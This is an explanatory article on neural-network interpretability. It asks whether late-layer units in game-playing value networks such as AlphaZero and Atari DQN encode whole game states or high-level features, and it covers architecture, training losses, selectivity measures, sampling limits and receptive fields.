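# Whether Late Layers of Game-Playing Networks Encode Whole Game States or High-Level Features

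## How a convolutional network evaluates a game position

A value network is a neural network that takes a game state as input and estimates how well the player will do from there. Programs that play chess, Go and video games use value networks to evaluate a position without playing it out to the end. Many of the best-known ones are convolutional networks, which process a board or screen through a stack of layers. Each layer applies small learned filters at every location. A layer consists of units, each of which outputs one number, its activation, for a given input. A unit "fires" when its activation passes a chosen threshold.

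Some accounts of these networks hold that certain units in the late layers fire for one complete game state and almost nothing else. Suppose a late unit fires for exactly one of ten thousand sampled chess positions, and in that position White can force mate by sacrificing the queen. The unit may be a whole-state unit, which would stop firing if an irrelevant pawn stood one square further on. Or it may respond to a high-level feature, a property that matters for play and is shared by states that look different, and the sample happened to contain only one example. The recorded activations are identical in both cases. No large published study has yet shown a whole-state unit directly, so judging whether such units exist depends largely on what goes into the network, what its layers compute and what its training rewards.

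### From board and screen to numbers

The network receives a board position as a stack of planes, which are grids of numbers the size of the board. AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind Go program that learned without human games, takes 17 planes of 19×19 (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). Eight planes mark the current player's stones with 1s, one plane for the current position and one for each of the seven preceding time steps. Eight more do the same for the opponent, and the last plane gives the colour to play. The input includes past positions because Go forbids repeating them, so the current stones alone do not determine which moves are legal.

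AlphaZero, the successor program for chess, shogi and Go, uses more planes for chess, 119 in total (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Each of eight time steps has 12 planes for the six piece types of each side and two for repetitions, which makes 112. Seven constant planes give the colour, castling rights, the move count and the number of moves without progress. A "state" in this sense therefore includes more than the current arrangement of pieces. The same arrangement at move 20 of one game and move 24 of another gives two different inputs, so a unit that fires for both has already generalised a little.

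Networks that play video games typically take pixels as input. *An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual preprocessing for Atari games, which shrinks each 210×160 colour frame to an 84×84 greyscale image and stacks the four most recent frames. The stack shows which way a ball is moving, which a single frame cannot. It holds 28,224 numbers, although the console's entire memory, which determines the true state of the game, is only 1,024 bits.

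### One convolution, step by step

A 3×3 convolution slides a small grid of weights across the planes. Take an invented filter for Go that detects a lone enemy stone in atari, meaning a stone with one free neighbouring point left, which the player can capture on the next move. The filter has one grid of weights for the player's own current stones and another for the opponent's:

$$
W_{\text{own}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}
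\qquad
W_{\text{opp}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&0\\-1&2&-1\\0&-1&0\end{pmatrix}
$$

Its weights on the other 15 planes are zero, and it adds a constant, the bias, of −4.

Centre the filter on an enemy stone that has the player's stones above, left and right of it and an empty point below. Multiply each weight by the number under it and add everything up: the three own stones give 3, the enemy stone gives 2, and the bias brings the total to 1. Remove one of the own stones and the total drops to 0. Put a second enemy stone on the empty point, so that the pair may have free points elsewhere, and the total is 3 + 2 − 1 − 4 = 0 again. Over an empty patch of board it is −4. The rectifier, or ReLU, then replaces every negative number with zero. In general, the activation at point (x, y) is

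$$
a_{x,y}=\max\Big(0,\; b+\sum_{k}\sum_{i=-1}^{1}\sum_{j=-1}^{1} w_{k,i,j}\,s_{k,\,x+i,\,y+j}\Big),
$$

where *s* is the input, *k* runs over its planes, *w* are the weights and *b* is the bias. Without the rectifier, a stack of convolutions would collapse into a single weighted sum, and extra layers would add nothing.

In this example, five points decide the result and the other 356 can hold anything, so the unit fires in a huge number of positions. But it misses a stone in atari at the edge of the board, where the missing row counts as zeros. Such a stone has only two enemy stones beside it, so the total is 2 + 2 − 4 = 0.

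Each learned filter applies the same weights at all 361 points of the Go board. Its output is called a channel, and the channel's value at one point is a unit, so each channel has 361 units that detect the same pattern in different places. Sharing weights this way suits Go because its rules are the same all over the board. Chess is a worse fit for convolutional networks, according to the AlphaZero paper, because a pawn may advance two squares only from its starting rank and a queen can cross the whole board in one move.

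A filter in the second layer takes the first layer's output channels as its input, rather than the stones themselves. AlphaGo Zero has 256 of these channels, so each 3 × 3 filter has 256 × 9 = 2,304 weights. The filter can therefore combine a feature such as "enemy stone in atari here" with features from other channels at nearby points. Each further layer enlarges a unit's receptive field, the part of the board that can affect it.

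### Residual blocks and the two heads

AlphaGo Zero arranges most of its convolutions in residual blocks. A block applies a convolution, a normalisation step that rescales the values of each channel, a ReLU, a second convolution and a second normalisation. It then adds its own original input back in and applies a final ReLU. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, write this for layer *l* as

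$$
\mathbf{z}^{l}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{z}^{l-1}+g^{l}(\mathbf{z}^{l-1})\big),
$$

where **z** is the full set of activations and *g* stands for the two convolutions. If a unit enters the block at 3 and the convolutions contribute −1, it leaves at 2; if they contribute −5, it leaves at 0.

The addition affects how to interpret a selective unit found late in the network. McGrath and colleagues note that the same unit in successive layers typically activates for similar input patterns. A unit that looks remarkable at layer 18 may therefore have inherited most of its behaviour from layer 12. A run of blocks could also narrow a broad response by subtracting from it on more and more positions. The final unit would then respond rarely, even though no single layer had stored a position.

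After the last block, the network splits into a value head and a policy head. In AlphaGo Zero, the value head begins with a single 1×1 filter, which reduces the 256 activations at each point to one weighted sum. A dense layer, in which every unit has a weight for every input, turns the resulting 361 numbers into 256. A final layer turns these into one number, which a tanh function squashes into the range from −1 to 1. A unit in the last block can thus affect the value estimate only through the sum at its own point. The policy head outputs a probability for each move. There are 362 possible moves in Go, counting the pass, and 8 × 8 × 73 = 4,672 in AlphaZero's chess encoding.

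Both heads take their input from the same tower of blocks. When Silver and colleagues compared this design for AlphaGo Zero with separate policy and value networks, the shared tower predicted moves slightly less accurately but had a lower value error and played about 600 points stronger on the Elo scale, the standard rating of playing strength. Because the heads share a tower, a late unit in such a network may help choose the move and have little to do with the evaluation.

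### What training rewards

AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. It picks each move with Monte Carlo tree search, a look-ahead that follows promising lines and averages the network's evaluations of the positions it reaches. Each finished game yields an outcome *z* of −1, 0 or +1, and training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

$$
l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .
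$$

The first term penalises a value estimate *v* that differs from the outcome. For example, an estimate of 0.6 in a game the player went on to lose gives a penalty of (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56. The middle term pushes the move probabilities **p** towards the probabilities **π** produced by the search, and the last term keeps the weights small.

A value network can easily memorise game outcomes, because every position from one game is labelled with the same outcome. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that this happened during the development of the original AlphaGo. DeepMind first trained a value network on complete games from an online Go server. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones, because it had memorised game outcomes. DeepMind then generated 30 million positions, each from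 a separate game, and training on these brought the two errors much closer, to 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

Value networks can therefore memorise, and how much they do depends heavily on the training data. But this result concerns the network's output, and doesn't show that individual units encode whole positions. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone, so a network can memorise the game's outcome using features shared by dozens of positions, without reserving a unit for any one of them. AlphaZero's later training also guarded against memorisation. The chess network studied by McGrath and colleagues was trained on an average of at most 30 positions from each game.

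Deep Q-networks (DQN), the standard value-based method for Atari, learn from the score as it comes in. The network outputs one estimate Q for each possible action, and the target for the action taken is

$$
r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),
$$

the reward just received plus the best estimate for the next state, discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1. With a reward of 10, a best next estimate of 50 and γ = 0.99, the target is 59.5. This is bootstrapping: the network learns partly from its own estimates, which shift as it learns. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls this moving target the method's central difficulty. The usual remedy is to compute the targets with an older copy of the network.

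Neither loss has a term for preserving the state. The value loss would not penalize a network for discarding half of a position's detail, as long as the estimate stayed accurate. As McGrath and colleagues point out, layers can discard information but cannot create it, so later layers cannot recover what an early layer drops. The policy loss does put some pressure on the network to keep detail, since it can hardly rank 4,672 moves without representing roughly where the pieces are.

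Work on MuZero, a later DeepMind program that plans inside a learned hidden representation, supports this. According to *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), MuZero learns that representation solely to predict rewards, policies and values. To tie the representation to what the agent observes, the experimenters had to add a separate loss for reconstructing the observation.

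Training on values can nonetheless move the representations of similar states apart. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) examines MountainCar, a small control task where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. States of high and low value are often close together in this task, and training strongly warped the representation space to separate them. One would expect the same in chess, where a single pawn move can turn a win into a draw. Training therefore favours late units that are sensitive to small differences that change the result. A whole-state unit would also have to be sensitive to differences that don't change the result, and the loss doesn't reward that except where it helps memorisation.

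### The two reference networks

Two networks serve as reference cases below. One is the AlphaZero chess network that McGrath and colleagues studied. The other is the Atari design that Mnih and colleagues introduced in 2015, which Such and colleagues reused for seven learning algorithms with some changes to the output layers.

| | AlphaZero chess network | Standard Atari network |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 8×8 board, 119 planes | 84×84 screen, 4 frames |
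| Convolutional part | 20 layers, 3×3 filters | 3 layers, filters of 8×8, 4×4 and 3×3 |
| Channels | 256 in every layer | 32, 64 and 64 |
| Units in the last convolutional layer | 16,384 | 3,136 |
| What follows | Policy head and value head | Dense layer of 512 units, then one output per action |

The chess column counts layers as McGrath and colleagues do, with one layer per block, at the point where the block's input is added to its output. A tower of one convolutional block and 19 residual blocks has 20 layers by this count, but 39 by the count that Silver and colleagues give for AlphaGo Zero, which includes every convolution.

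Convolutional networks are no longer the strongest in chess. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, now uses transformers, which treat the 64 squares as a sequence of tokens and let each square use information from every other within a single layer. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found that a transformer with 191 million parameters made the engine over 100 Elo stronger than a convolutional network with 195 million. The training objective has changed much less. Leela's value head still learns from the game's final outcome and its policy head from the search, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes.

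### Superposition, sparse autoencoders and probes

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) offers an explanation for why many units respond to more than one feature. A network can store more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. For example, two units can store three features along the directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which lie 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, reading along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU removes the two false readings. If the first two features are active together, they interfere, and each reads ½ instead of 1. The scheme therefore works as long as features seldom occur together, but the first unit's value depends on all three features.

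*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition. A feature present in only one game state is about as rare as possible, so on this account a network that stored single positions would be more likely to spread each one across many units than to give each its own. The theory still allows dedicated units. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that units with one meaning and units with several can coexist in the same layer, and that the most important or frequent features may get their own units.

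A sparse autoencoder separates the features mixed together in a layer's activations. It is a second network trained to reconstruct those activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, with penalties for reconstruction error and for the number or total strength of the features used. The researcher then looks at the inputs that activate a given feature most strongly. For a transformer trained to predict human chess moves, Monroe and colleagues used a related method called a transcoder, which predicts the output of a computation from its input, and obtained 8,192 features. Many matched forks, pins and other known tactics. Some made no sense from their top positions alone and became clear only once the researchers saw which squares had activated them, so judging a unit from a handful of whole boards can be misleading.

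A probe is a small model trained to predict a concept, chosen in advance by the researcher, from a layer's activations. McGrath and colleagues fitted linear probes to all 16,384 activations of a layer, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero, and tested them on positions the probes had not seen. The concepts ranged from whether a side still has both bishops to the full evaluation of the chess engine Stockfish. As controls, they trained probes on the raw input, to see what the network's computation had added, and on random numbers, to check that a probe could not simply fit anything. If a probe succeeds, the layer holds the information in a form that is easy to read out, but the network may not use it. Because a probe can draw on hundreds of units at once, its success also doesn't show what any single unit responds to.

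## What a whole-state unit is and how to recognise one from activations

To learn what a single unit responds to, a researcher runs the network on many states and records the unit's activation for each. The states that push it above a chosen threshold *t* make up its firing set,

$$
F=\{\,s\in S : r(s)>t\,\},
$$

where *S* is the set of all legal states and *r*(*s*) is the activation on state *s*. In chess or Go a researcher only ever sees the few members of this set that happen to be in the sample, and most of the difficulty comes from that.

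### Definitions

A local feature is a property of a small region of the board or screen, such as a lone Go stone in atari. A global feature depends on the whole board but holds for many states, like the material balance in chess, which is the difference in value between the two sides' pieces. High-level features matter for play and recur in states that look different. They can be local, like a threat to complete a line of four in Connect Four, which involves a handful of squares, or global, like the fact that a chess endgame is drawn, which may depend on every piece. A whole-state unit is a unit whose firing set contains exactly one state.

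| What the unit detects | Chess example | Firing set | If an irrelevant pawn moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local feature | White knight on f5 | Every position with a knight there | Keeps firing |
| Global feature | White is exactly a rook ahead | Every position with that balance | Keeps firing |
| High-level feature | White can force mate by sacrificing the queen | Positions that may share little else | Keeps firing |
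| Whole state | One particular position | That position | Stops |

Global features and whole states are easy to confuse because a unit needs information from the entire board to detect either. For example, "White is exactly a rook ahead" is a global feature, not a whole state, because it is true in a huge number of positions. A whole-state unit must depend on every square, but many other units do too, so this dependence isn't enough to identify one.

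A researcher also has to decide in advance what counts as one state, because AlphaZero can receive the same arrangement of chess pieces as many different inputs. Strictly, a whole-state unit fires for only one input. A unit that fires for one arrangement, however the game reached it, is a slightly weaker case and worth reporting as such.

### Where the two explanations disagree

Suppose a unit fires on a position where White can force a smothered mate, a checkmate by a knight against a king hemmed in by its own pieces. To tell whether the unit detects smothered mates or only this position, we can test it on states that keep the mate but change something else, whether an irrelevant pawn or, in a smothered mate from another game, most of the board. A high-level unit keeps firing on these states, while a whole-state unit stops. Evidence that a unit reliably detects smothered mates is therefore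 evidence against its being a whole-state unit. Some other obvious tests can't distinguish the two, because both kinds of unit should stop firing if the king is given an escape square, and neither should fire on 10,000 ordinary positions without a smothered mate.

Testing a unit on random positions gives little evidence about whether it encodes a whole state or a rare feature. If a feature occurs in a share *p* of all positions, a unit that detects it stays inactive on all *n* random positions with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a feature found in one position out of 100,000 and a sample of 10,000, that probability is about 0.90. A whole-state unit would stay inactive with a probability of almost 1, so seeing no activation favours the whole-state explanation by a factor of only 1.1.

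A unit that fires on one smothered mate but not on others could still encode a high-level feature, because it may detect something narrower, such as smothered mates in the corner after a queen sacrifice on g8. Each added condition makes the feature rarer and its description longer. With enough conditions, the description specifies the entire board, and encoding the feature is the same as encoding the whole state. The number of positions that activate the unit is therefore more informative than a yes-or-no label for whether it encodes a whole state.

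Some selective units fit neither description. Puddle World is a simple test task whose state is a point on a two-dimensional map, so one plot can show a unit's response to every state. *The Utility of Sparse Representations for Control in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Kumaraswamy and colleagues, 2019) plots these responses for 20 randomly chosen units from each of several value networks. In a network trained with a penalty that encourages sparse activation, each unit responded only to a small patch of the map. In an ordinary network, some units responded to a large part of it. A unit that responds only to a small patch is highly selective, but it fires for a state and its near neighbours, whereas a whole-state unit has to stay silent for the neighbours.

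### Mirror images, video frames and rare motifs

Connect Four players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows and try to line up four. The game plays the same when reflected left to right. After eight moves there are 184,275 legal positions according to OEIS's *Number of legal 7 X 6 Connect-Four positions after n plies*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. A companion entry, *Number of positions in game "Connect Four"*, treats mirror images as one position and gives 92,244. (Twice that is 213 too many, so 213 positions are their own mirror image.)

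A position and its reflection are different inputs to the network, and convolution doesn't automatically treat them alike, because it applies each filter across the board without flipping it. A unit that fires only for those two positions fails the strict definition because its firing set has two members, but it is still much closer to a stored position than to a motif. It makes sense to count firing sets both with and without merging reflections, and to say which count a claim uses.

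Suppose the player's character in a video game stands still for twenty consecutive inputs while small details on the screen change, and a unit fires throughout. Its firing set contains twenty inputs with different pixels, but they all record a single event, so they are poor evidence that the unit generalises. A strict whole-state unit in an Atari network would fire for one stack of four frames and not for the next. For video games, it is more useful to ask whether the unit fires again in another playthrough when the same situation comes up with a different score on the screen.

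Repeated states cause the opposite error. A sample of 1,000 chess games with 60 positions each contains the starting position 1,000 times. A whole-state unit that fired only on that position would fire on 1.7% of the sample and look unremarkable. A researcher therefore needs to remove duplicates before counting.

Whole-state units are hardest to distinguish from feature detectors when a strategic motif occurs only once in the sample. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes neurons, in a brain region involved in memory, that respond on average to only 1–3% of the pictures a patient sees. Researchers could work out from their firing which person a picture showed, but generally not which picture of that person it was. If the experimenters had used one picture per person, the same neurons could have passed for detectors of single pictures. Likewise, if the sample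 contains only one smothered mate, we can't tell from the activations whether a unit responds to the motif or to that exact state. The remedy is to collect more smothered mates, or to edit the one at hand to create near-miss states.

### Measures of selectivity

The simplest measure is activation frequency, the share of sampled states on which the unit fires. In a sample of *n* distinct states, a whole-state unit scores 1/*n* if its state is included and 0 otherwise. The score depends on the threshold for counting the unit as firing, and it doesn't measure how strongly the unit fires.

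A common measure that takes strength into account is the Treves–Rolls sparseness. Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, used it for neurons in the visual cortex of macaques:

$$
a=\frac{\left(\frac1n\sum_{i} r_i\right)^2}{\frac1n\sum_{i} r_i^2}
$$

Here *rᵢ* is the response to stimulus *i*. If a unit fires with the same strength *r* on *k* of *n* states and not at all on the others, the mean is *kr*/*n* and the mean square is *kr*²/*n*, so *a* = *k*/*n*. A unit that responds equally to every state has the maximum *a* of 1. For graded responses, *a* can be read as an effective share of states.

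The value of *a* depends heavily on what counts as zero. If a unit responds to one state with 10 and to nine others with 1, the mean is 1.9 and the mean square is 10.9, so *a* = 0.33. Subtracting the baseline of 1 from every response lowers *a* to 0.1. In Rolls and Tovee's recordings of neurons responding to 68 images, the average *a* fell from 0.65 to 0.33 when they subtracted each neuron's spontaneous firing rate. Activations after a ReLU have a natural zero, but activations before it can be negative, and the formula doesn't work with negative values. For example, a unit that outputs +1 and −1 equally often gets *a* = 0, which looks like extreme selectivity.

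A third measure is the gap between the strongest and second-strongest response, for instance (*r*₁ − *r*₂)/*r*₁. It is 1 if only one state activates the unit, and 0 if the top two tie. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied a related standard to over 5,000 units of AlexNet, an image classifier, in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They call a unit "localist" for a class if every image of the class activates it more than any image outside the class. No unit passed. The test is far too easy for single states, because every unit passes it for the state that activates it most, unless there is a tie, so identifying a whole-state unit has to depend on the size of the gap.

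Gale and colleagues also computed a selectivity index, (μ_in − μ_out)/(μ_in + μ_out), which compares the average response inside a class with the average outside it, and found that it gave misleadingly high estimates. The table below shows why, using four invented units and 10,000 distinct states. The last column treats the top state as a class containing only that state.

| Unit | States with activation above 0 | Treves–Rolls *a* | Gap | Contrast with average |
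|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 100 on one state, 0 on the rest | 1 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| B: 100 on one state, 0.1 on the rest | 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| C: 100 on 120 states, 0 on the rest | 120 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.98 |
| D: 0.001 on one state, 0 on the rest | 1 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

Units B and C have the same *a*, although B responds much more strongly to one state than to any other and C responds equally to 120. The gap clearly separates them, but the contrast with the average barely does, because 119 other strong responses have little effect on an average over 9,999 states. No column distinguishes A from D, because all these measures ignore overall scale. Only the raw activations show that D hardly responds.

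Finally, a researcher can inspect the states that activate the unit most strongly and look for what they share. Only one state would activate a whole-state unit, so the rest of the top-ranked states would be an arbitrary selection with activation zero. Inspection is the only one of these methods that can suggest *which* feature a unit detects, but its results are easy to misread.

### Selective units and sparse layers

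Imagine the recorded activations as a table with one row per state and one column per unit. Selectivity over states concerns a column: on how many states does this unit fire? Population sparsity concerns a row: how many units fire on this state? The same formula works in both directions. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* computes both with a rescaled version,

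$$
S=\frac{1-a}{1-1/n},
$$

which runs from 0 for an equal response to everything to 1 for a response to one item only. For population sparsity, *n* is the number of units instead of the number of states.

If we count only whether units fire, the average share of units that fire on a position equals the average share of positions on which a unit fires. For example, if an average of 5% of the 16,384 units in AlphaZero's last block fire on each position, or about 819 units, then the average unit fires on 5% of positions. But these averages don't show how selective individual units are. Suppose 5 units in a layer of 100 fire on every position and the other 95 never fire. Only 5% of the layer is active at any time, yet no unit distinguishes one position from another. If all 100 units instead fire on the same single position and no others, each is a whole-state unit, even though the layer is fully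 active on that position.

Reports that a game-playing network is "sparse" are therefore weak evidence about single units. *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miahi and colleagues, 2022) found high sparsity in Rainbow, an extension of DQN, on Atari games. But that figure describes a whole layer, and a layer can be that sparse even if every active unit fires for thousands of frames.

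The overlap between states is more informative. Liu and colleagues took five states spread across Puddle World and counted how many of the 256 units in the last hidden layer were active in both states for pairs of them. The average was 54.0 in the ordinary network and 8.8 in the one trained to be sparse. In a layer of only whole-state units, the overlap between any two states would be zero.

### Tic-tac-toe: checking every position

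Tic-tac-toe is small enough to remove the sampling problem. Nine squares, each with three possible contents, give 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, but most cannot arise in play. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, gives 5,478 legal positions, or 765 after merging rotations and reflections. A short program by Mueller, in *Count number of TicTacToe states in the DAG model*, enumerates the legal positions by playing out every sequence of moves and skipping any position it has already reached.

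A researcher can run a network on all 5,478 positions and see each unit's complete firing set. If a unit fires for one position and is silent on all others, then

$$
a=\frac{(r/5478)^2}{r^2/5478}=\frac{1}{5478}\approx 0.00018 .
$$

A unit that fires equally for all eight orientations of one position has *a* = 8/5,478, or about 0.0015. A unit for a simple high-level feature, such as X having completed a line, would fire for 626 of the 5,478 positions and have *a* = 0.11, about 600 times the value for a single state. These 5,478 positions include finished games, which a program may never pass to its network. Leaving them out changes both the number of positions and the smallest possible *a*.

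This method could identify a whole-state unit conclusively, without statistics. Such a unit would be weaker evidence about chess, because a network with a few thousand units could have one for nearly every position in tic-tac-toe.

### Connect Four: what a sample can rule out

The standard Connect Four board has 4,531,985,219,092 possible positions. Böck (2025) confirmed this number in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* with a method that handles large sets of positions at once, and OEIS gives the same total. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) explains that the total includes finished games and counts mirror images separately.

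Suppose a unit fires strongly on one Connect Four position and stays silent on 10,000 others drawn at random. If it fires on a share *p* of all positions, the chance that it stays silent on all 10,000 is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003, so with 95% confidence the unit fires on at most 0.03% of positions. In general, the limit after *n* silent positions is about 3/*n*, a shortcut that *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Connect Four has 4.53 trillion positions, so even a unit this selective could fire on up to 1.36 billion of them.

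Even this limit is too low if the firing position came from the same random sample. The unit has then fired on one of *n* positions, and the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 2.1 billion positions. The 3/*n* rule applies to a sample drawn after the researcher has picked out the unit.

A larger sample lowers the limit only slowly. If the unit is silent on a million sampled positions, the limit is still 13.6 million. Ruling out even one further position with 95% confidence would require sampling 95% of all positions, and checking the rest would then take little extra work. Checking every position is conceivable for Connect Four, where a network evaluating a million positions per second would finish in 52 days. Chess and Go have far too many positions for this, so no amount of passive recording can establish a whole-state unit in those games.

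Research on single neurons in the brain met the same limit. Some neurons in the medial temporal lobe respond to pictures of one celebrity and to none of 100 other pictures, which suggests a "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds to only one person or object. In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) used recordings of 1,425 units from 11 patients to estimate what share of the things a person recognises such a cell responds to. Their best estimate was 0.54%. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, each cell responds to some 50 to 150 of them. The experimenters had shown about 88 pictures per session, far too few to reveal most of those objects.

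The 3/*n* limit also applies only to the kind of position sampled. A uniform sample of all Connect Four positions consists mostly of crowded boards, many of which no sensible player would reach. By Böck's count, 33 discs is the most common number, with 497 billion positions. More than a third of the positions with 27 discs are finished games. A sample from the network's own games would be closer to the positions used in training, but the limit would then apply only to positions of that kind.

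A large sample can still cover only a narrow part of a game. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Connect-4* (1995) contains all 67,557 positions with exactly eight discs, no winner yet and no forced next move. A unit that detects a late-game threat could be inactive on all of them and still fire on billions of fuller boards.

### How ordinary units come to look like whole-state units

Searching through many units makes the small-sample problem much worse. Suppose each of 16,384 units detects a feature that occurs in one position out of 10,000, which in Connect Four is about 450 million positions. On a random sample of 10,000 positions, about 37% of the units would fire exactly once, so a researcher would find some 6,000 apparent whole-state units in a layer that has none. Testing another 100,000 random positions would expose the error, because practically all of these units would fire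 again.

Correlated samples carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Wang and colleagues note that temporally correlated data make it difficult to apply analysis methods from other fields to reinforcement learning. A locked pawn structure, for example, tends to last through most of a chess game, so 10,000 positions from 100 games provide only about 100 independent observations of it, and the 95% limit is nearer 3% than 0.03%. Sampling one position from each of 10,000 games would be far better.

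The choice of threshold can also make a unit look more selective than it is. Waydo and colleagues estimated that neurons respond to 0.54% of stimuli when a response had to exceed the baseline by five standard deviations, and to 1.2% when three were enough. A threshold set relative to a unit's own maximum can hide many substantial activations. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* reports that 0.5% of cells were active "at half maximal response". By that criterion, a unit with one activation of 100 and 5,000 activations of 49 fires only once. Plotting activation frequency against the threshold is safer. For a true whole-state unit the curve is flat, because every threshold between zero and the maximum gives the same single state.

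Near-dead units pass nearly every test. A dead unit outputs zero on every input, so *a* is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A near-dead unit, like unit D in the table above, may cross zero once by a tiny margin and get a perfect score for selectivity. Liu and colleagues excluded units that were never active in their sample before measuring how much of a layer was in use, but that filter would not exclude unit D. A researcher can compare the unit's largest activation with those of other units in its layer, and check how large its output weights are. Ablation (switching the unit off) would show whether it affects play. In the brain recordings, unresponsive cells also made responses look more selective. When Waydo and colleagues left out half of these cells, the estimated share of stimuli that a cell responds to rose from 0.54% to 0.9%.

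Displays of top examples can mislead even when the sample is huge. Gale and colleagues describe an AlexNet unit for which 59 of the 60 most activating images, out of about 720,000, showed monarch butterflies. Those 60 images make the unit look like a butterfly detector, but it was active on more than 120,000 images and inactive on 72 of the 1,241 butterfly images. At the activation threshold that best separated butterflies from everything else, over 99% of the images above the threshold showed something else. Butterflies were so rare in the dataset that a modest error rate on the other images produced far more false alarms than hits.

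A single game state is much rarer among positions than monarch butterflies were among those images. A display of one striking position followed by a few weaker ones does not show how many thousands of moderate responses lie further down. Gale and colleagues plotted the activation for every image. For a game network, a histogram of all activations would show the full range of responses, and it could be accompanied by example positions from the middle and top of that range.

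## What depth and width allow a unit to encode

A unit that encodes a whole game state must depend on every square of the board. A network's architecture can therefore rule out many units before anyone records an activation, because a unit can't encode a square that can't affect it. In a convolutional network, depth determines how much of the board can affect a unit, and width determines how many units a layer has available.

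### How much of the board can affect a unit

To find a unit's receptive field, work backwards. In a stack of 3×3 filters, a unit takes its input from a 3×3 square of the layer below. Each unit in that square takes its input from its own 3×3 square one layer further down, and together these cover 5×5. Every layer adds one square on each side, so after *L* layers the field is 2*L* + 1 squares wide. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives a general formula for filters of width *k* that move *s* squares at a time, a step called the stride:

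$$
r=1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i
$$

On a chessboard, corner units need the most convolutions before their receptive fields cover the whole board. A unit on a1 is seven squares from the far edge, so it needs seven, while a unit on d4 needs only four. AlphaZero applies one convolution and then two in each residual block, so every unit's receptive field covers the board by the end of layer 4 of 20, as McGrath and colleagues count layers. On a 19×19 Go board, a corner point needs 18 convolutions and the centre point nine. In a tower of the same shape, the eighteenth convolution is in layer 10.

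Early Go networks were not that deep. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained networks to predict the moves of human players. Their largest had 12 layers, the first with 5×5 filters and the rest with 3×3, which gives a field 1 + 4 + 11 × 2 = 27 points wide. Only the 81 points nearest the centre have a field that covers the whole board. A three-layer version, with a field no more than 11 points wide, had no such units at all, yet it predicted 48.0% of moves correctly, against 55.2% for 12 layers of the same width. (Some of the input planes already summarised distant stones. One marked moves that start a successful ladder, a zigzag chase that can run across the entire board.)

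In the standard Atari network, the three convolutional layers have filter widths of 8, 4 and 3 and strides of 4, 2 and 1. Their units' receptive fields are therefore 8 pixels wide in the first layer, 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 in the second and 20 + 2 × 8 = 36 in the third. A third-layer unit receives input from 36×36 of the 84×84 pixels, or 18% of the screen. Two screens that differ only in the other 82% produce the same activation in that unit, so no convolutional unit can be a whole-state unit. A convolutional unit may still fire only once in a recording if its patch of the screen looked a certain way only once. The first units that can depend on the whole screen are the 512 in the dense layer.

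### Influence within the field

A square inside the receptive field can affect a unit, but its influence may be tiny. If all weights are equal and there is no ReLU, a square's influence depends on the number of routes from it to the unit through the layers. After seven convolutions, only one route leads from h8 to the unit on a1, with a diagonal step in every layer, while 16,129 routes lead there from a1 itself.

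Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved that in many such networks the influence approaches a bell curve around the unit's own position. The curve's width grows only with the square root of the number of layers, so the influential region takes up a shrinking share of the field as the network gets deeper. They also measured influence in an image classifier with 17 residual blocks, whose top units had a field of 74×74 on images of 32×32 pixels. Even after training, the influential region did not fill the image, though training had widened it considerably. The bell curve describes the default, and learned weights can strengthen the one route from h8 as much as the task requires.

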